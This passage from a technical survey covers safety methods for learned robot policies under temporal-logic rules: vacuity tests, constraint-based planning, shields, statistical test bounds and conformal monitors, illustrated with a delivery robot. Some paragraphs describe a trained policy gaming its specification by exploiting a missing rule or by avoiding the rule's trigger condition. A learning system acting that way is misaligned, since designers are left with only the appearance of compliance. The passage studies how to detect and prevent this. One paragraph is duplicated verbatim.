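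The human studies are a reason not to rely too heavily on people inspecting a formula, especially when the formula is invalid and the reader is inclined to approve it. Siu and colleagues suggest several ideas to test, including showing people several specifications and asking which is right, adding example behaviours, and training people to look for rule-breaking cases as auditors do.

A program can detect vacuity without human judgement by replacing the consequence of a conditional rule with something false and evaluating the rule again. If a recording still satisfies the rule, the condition never came true. This test immediately flags the robot that never picks up a parcel. A single vacuous run is often harmless, since the robot meets no pedestrians on many deliveries, so the designer should track the share of runs that are vacuous. If that share climbs from 20% to 90% during training,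 the policy has probably learned to avoid the condition.

The clearest advantage of formulas is that they are easier to correct. A designer can change one threshold and relabel all 19,900 pairs from 200 stored runs without anyone rewatching a video. A reward model has no such threshold to edit. Adding examples of a failure and refitting the model may help, as it did with the stop-sign violations, but the model may still be wrong on similar cases. However, a new formula can use only what the robot recorded, so it can't check whether the parcel left the robot if nobody logged that. The policy also needs retraining, and the corrected formula may have another gap.

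Automatic repair addresses a narrower problem. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar (2026) describes in a thesis summary, revises a specification when a learner fails to satisfy it. It finds the subgoal that causes trouble and tightens a predicate, adds a waypoint, splits the starting region or looks for another route. This helps when a formula is too coarse to learn from. But a policy that exploits a missing rule can still satisfy the specification as written, so it doesn't trigger a repair.

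Testing the formula alone won't reveal a missing rule, because nothing in the formula refers to it. People watching the robot may notice the problem, as they would if it drove away with the parcel still on board. The most useful runs to show them are those from the trained policy that satisfy the formula, since training makes the policy exploit a gap more often when doing so increases its reward. If the policy exploits a gap in 10% of its runs, 30 randomly chosen videos have a 96% chance of including at least one example, but the chance falls to 3% if it does so in one run in a thousand.

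## Enforcing and testing compliance outside the preference signal

A policy trained on preferences can break the rule even when the formula and inputs are correct, as Logic-VLA still did on about one flight in five. A preference signal makes some behaviours more likely than others but forbids none. The alternative is to restrict the robot to behaviours the rule allows, and use preferences only to choose among them.

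### Planning with the rule as a constraint

A designer can compute the robot's actions with an optimiser instead of training a policy. Cardona and colleagues published a method for doing this with weighted STL in 2023, and *Formal Methods for Multi-Robot Systems* (Cardona Calderon, 2025) develops it further. The planner needs the robot's starting state, a model of how it moves, limits on its controls, and a formula with weights, which may come from a user's comparisons. Karagulle and colleagues note that once the weights are fixed, the formula becomes a set of linear constraints with some whole-number variables. The planning problem is then a mixed-integer linear program, which can also be used to find the weights.

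The unknowns are now the robot's actions. The movement model links each state to the next, for instance as x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where u(t) is the action at time t. In one common encoding, each operator gets a variable r for its weighted score:

- And, always: r ≤ wᵢ·rᵢ for every part i
- Or, eventually: r ≤ wᵢ·rᵢ + M·(1 − bᵢ) for every part i, where each bᵢ is 0 or 1 and exactly one of them is 1

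M is so large that the constraint has no effect when bᵢ = 0, so r only has to stay below the one part that the solver selects. This means r can never exceed the true weighted score. The planner then solves

maximise r − λ · (control effort), subject to r ≥ ε

where r is the score of the whole formula, ε is a small positive number and λ sets how much the planner cares about saving effort. Positive weights never change the sign of a score, so r ≥ ε implies that the plan satisfies the rule, whatever the weights. The user's preferences affect only the objective.

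If the delivery robot's five runs were the only possible plans, the constraint would leave A and B, and the weights would decide between them. Weights that rank the near-collision D above the harmless E do no damage as long as a compliant plan exists, because the constraint excludes both D and E.

If the model is right, every plan the solver returns satisfies the rule. If the solver runs out of time before finding the best plan, the user gets a less pleasant ride, but still a compliant one. Small errors in the weights may not matter much. In Cardona Calderon's case studies, the planned path keeps a similar shape over a range of weights and switches to a different route outside that range.

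For a delivery robot, the hard part of the model is predicting where people will walk. Requiring a margin of 0.2 metres protects against prediction errors of up to 0.2 metres in each distance, though the margin must also cover movement between the planned moments. The robot can also plan repeatedly, carrying out the first part of each plan and then measuring again. This corrects small errors, as long as each new planning problem still has a solution.

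Solving time is the other difficulty. Uzun and Açıkmeşe note that these programs scale poorly with the number of yes-or-no variables in the worst case. "At least 1 metre from a person" isn't a linear condition, so a planner might draw a square around each person and require the robot to be to the left, to the right, in front or behind. That takes four yes-or-no variables per person per moment. With five people and 100 moments, the plan needs 2,000 such variables, plus 100 for choosing when to reach the dock. Doubling the number of moments doubles both numbers, and in the worst case each extra variable can double the solver's work. Solvers usually discard most combinations early, but this isn't guaranteed, which is a problem when a robot needs a new plan every tenth of a second.

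### When no plan satisfies the rule

A preference signal always ranks some plan first, but a constraint may rule out every plan. The solver can then prove that no plan in its model satisfies the rule. This is useful to know, but the robot still needs an action to take.

One option is to relax the deadlines. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest total extension of the time bounds that makes a task feasible. If the dock zone is 24 metres away and the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, the ten-second deadline becomes twelve seconds. This can't help when somebody steps out of a doorway 60 centimetres in front of the robot, because more time doesn't undo the violation.

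When a mission is infeasible, Cardona Calderon satisfies it partially, giving priority to the most important objectives. The ranking of D against E then matters again, so it seems better to set the order of violations separately from the user's weights.

### Shields

A planner of this kind replaces the trained policy. A shield keeps the policy and blocks or replaces its unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one before training starts:

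1. They turn the rule into an automaton with an error state.
2. They describe what the environment can do in a second automaton, which can be much coarser than a simulator but must include everything that can really happen.
3. They combine the two into a game. At each step the environment picks an observation, and then the robot picks an action.
4. They find the winning states, from which the robot can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
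5. The shield allows an action only if it leads to another winning state.

Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Checking only the next second would not reveal that limit. The combined game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

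The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. If the shield replaces unsafe choices, the learner may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. In a simulated car, an unshielded learner was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never hit one and learned faster.

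Shields of this kind cover only safety rules, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. They can cover "reach the dock within 10 seconds" but not "eventually reach the dock". The environment model can also make a rule impossible to enforce. If the model lets people walk up to the delivery robot, no action can guarantee a distance of 1 metre, and the game has no winning state. The designer could instead require the robot to stand still whenever somebody is within 1 metre. A robot driving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one second and 1 metre to stop. If people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the shield has to start braking the robot when somebody is 3.5 metres away.

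If a person runs at the robot, this violates the shield's model of its environment, and the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the robot, so from then on the shield allows every action. This makes sense in the proof, which only covers environments that fit the model, but an emergency stop would be a better default on a real robot.

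### A shield on learned robot policies

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) applies a similar idea to three pretrained policies that follow written instructions in simulated houses. Its method also handles tasks with deadlines. Before each step, the method simulates every available action followed by a backup policy built only to satisfy the STL rule. If the simulated run violates the rule, the method sets that action's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This gives the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy of any distribution that excludes the blocked actions. Preference training uses the same measure as a penalty.

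In one demonstration, a robot was instructed to find an alarm clock, under a rule that it dock at a charger within 150 steps, stay there for ten steps, and keep out of the bedroom. The unmodified policy went straight to the clock in the bedroom. With the rule enforced, the robot docked first and then found another clock in the bathroom.

A larger test required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. The researchers ran each combination 200 times, using two backup policies trained in different ways. The robot satisfied the rule in every run with the method and in none without it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot found the laptop.

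| Pretrained policy | Unmodified | First backup policy | Second backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

The zero for the unmodified policies shows only that they had never received the rule, so the test does not compare shielding with preference training. The losses are more informative. SPOC, which learned by imitation, had the largest loss, probably because following the rule led it to places unlike those in its demonstrations. The second backup policy caused larger losses than the first for all three policies, and Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that this is because it left fewer actions available.

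Both backup policies were trained with reinforcement learning, which guarantees little by itself. The guarantee comes from simulating the backup policy and checking the result. The proof requires the backup policy to satisfy the rule from the starting position, and the simulation to match the robot's real movements exactly. The houses were static and their floor plans were known. If the real robot slips and no action passes the check any more, the method follows the backup policy without a guarantee that it will satisfy the rule.

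A shield against moving objects also depends on perception. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the hazard, a detector finds it in the image, and a depth measurement turns it into a region that the robot arm must avoid. If the model identifies the wrong object, the arm will avoid the wrong region, even if the filter's mathematics is sound.

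### What clean test runs can show

A designer without a good model can still test the finished policy. If it violates the rule with probability p, then n independent runs will all comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no violations. One violation in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Yüksel and Aksaray's 200 runs without a violation support a bound of 1.5% for each combination without relying on their theorem, but only in the simulated house where they ran the test.

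Under a 1% bound, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day could still break the rule every other day on average. To support a bound of one in 100,000, the designer needs 300,000 runs without a violation.

The calculation also assumes that the checker detects every violation. If it detects only 60% of them at random, 300 clean runs support a bound of 1.7%. Testing many policies also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each break the rule in 1% of runs, and tests each one 300 times. There is a 63% chance that at least one passes, so the team should test its chosen policy again on fresh runs.

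Most importantly, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the delivery robot breaks the rule in 20% of runs through crowds and never otherwise. If 1% of runs in the test building meet a crowd, the violation rate is 0.2%, and there is a 55% chance that 300 runs will show no violation. In a hospital where half the runs meet a crowd, the same robot breaks the rule in 10% of runs, ten times the bound. More runs in the test building would make the bound tighter but no more relevant to the hospital.

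### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose a program predicts the delivery robot's distance to people over the next few seconds. The designer records 99 runs and sorts the largest error from each. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them, so it exceeds the 95th smallest with a probability of at most 5%. The designer must use the largest error in each run because a single violation breaks an "always" rule.

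*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) combines such bounds with robustness to decide when to override a learned controller. The method computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory within the error bound and triggers the override if it is negative. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres and the predicted closest distance is 1.5 metres, the worst case is 1.1 metres and the robot carries on. If the predicted distance is 1.3 metres, the worst case is 0.9 metres and the override takes over. The designer should collect the 99 runs with the override switched on, because it changes how the robot moves.

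The probability in such a guarantee can refer to different things. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) calibrates its monitor both for whole episodes and for randomly chosen moments, with a 10% error allowance. The guarantee for random moments is much weaker for safety, because a monitor that is wrong at one moment in ten could be wrong at some point in every episode. The guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits how often a failure detector raises a false alarm, but not how many failures it misses.

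That work also stresses that calibration and test runs must be independent and come from the same distribution, so conformal methods share the main weakness of the 3/n bound. Researchers have proposed two fixes. The override above uses the first, which widens the error bound to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. If this raises the bound from 0.4 to 0.6 metres, a predicted distance of 1.5 metres also triggers the override. The designer has to choose how large a change to allow for, and cannot determine this from runs under the old conditions.

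If this raises the bound from 0.4 to 0.6 metres, a predicted distance of 1.5 metres also triggers the override. The designer has to choose how large a change to allow for, and cannot determine this from runs under the old conditions.

The other repair gives more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for STL formulas learned from data, estimating the weights from a small deployment dataset. The same weighting could apply to tests of a policy, but it cannot make up for having few runs in the new conditions. In the hospital example, each of the three crowded runs among the 300 would get a weight of 50, and each of the others about 0.5. Three runs would then carry half the total weight, and the whole set would provide only as much information as about 12 equally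 weighted runs.

### What each method needs

| Method | Before use | While the robot runs | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with the rule as a constraint | A model of the robot and its surroundings | Current measurements and a fast enough solver | Compliance of every plan, if the model is right |
| Shield | A model of everything the environment can do | Reliable measurements of what the rule mentions | No violations while the environment fits the model |
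| Statistical test | Many independent, representative runs and a reliable checker | Unchanged conditions | An upper bound on the violation rate |
| Conformal monitor | A predictor and representative calibration runs | Current measurements and similar conditions | An error bound that holds with a stated probability |
| Training on a checker's pairs | Recorded runs and a reliable checker | The policy's usual inputs | More frequent compliance, with no stated bound |

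Preference training requires the least from the robot during deployment. The checker can use exact distances from a simulator during training, and the trained policy can then run on camera images alone, whereas a shield needs those distances at every step. Preference training also needs no model of how people move, which is often unavailable.

The methods work well together. If a policy would break the rule in 18% of runs and a shield fails to stop one such violation in 100, the combined rate is 0.18%. Training the policy down to 2% cuts the combined rate to 0.02%, and the shield probably reduces task success less because it has fewer actions to replace. These combined rates hold only if the policy and the shield fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, they may both miss the same person in the dim east corridor, so the designer has to test them together there.
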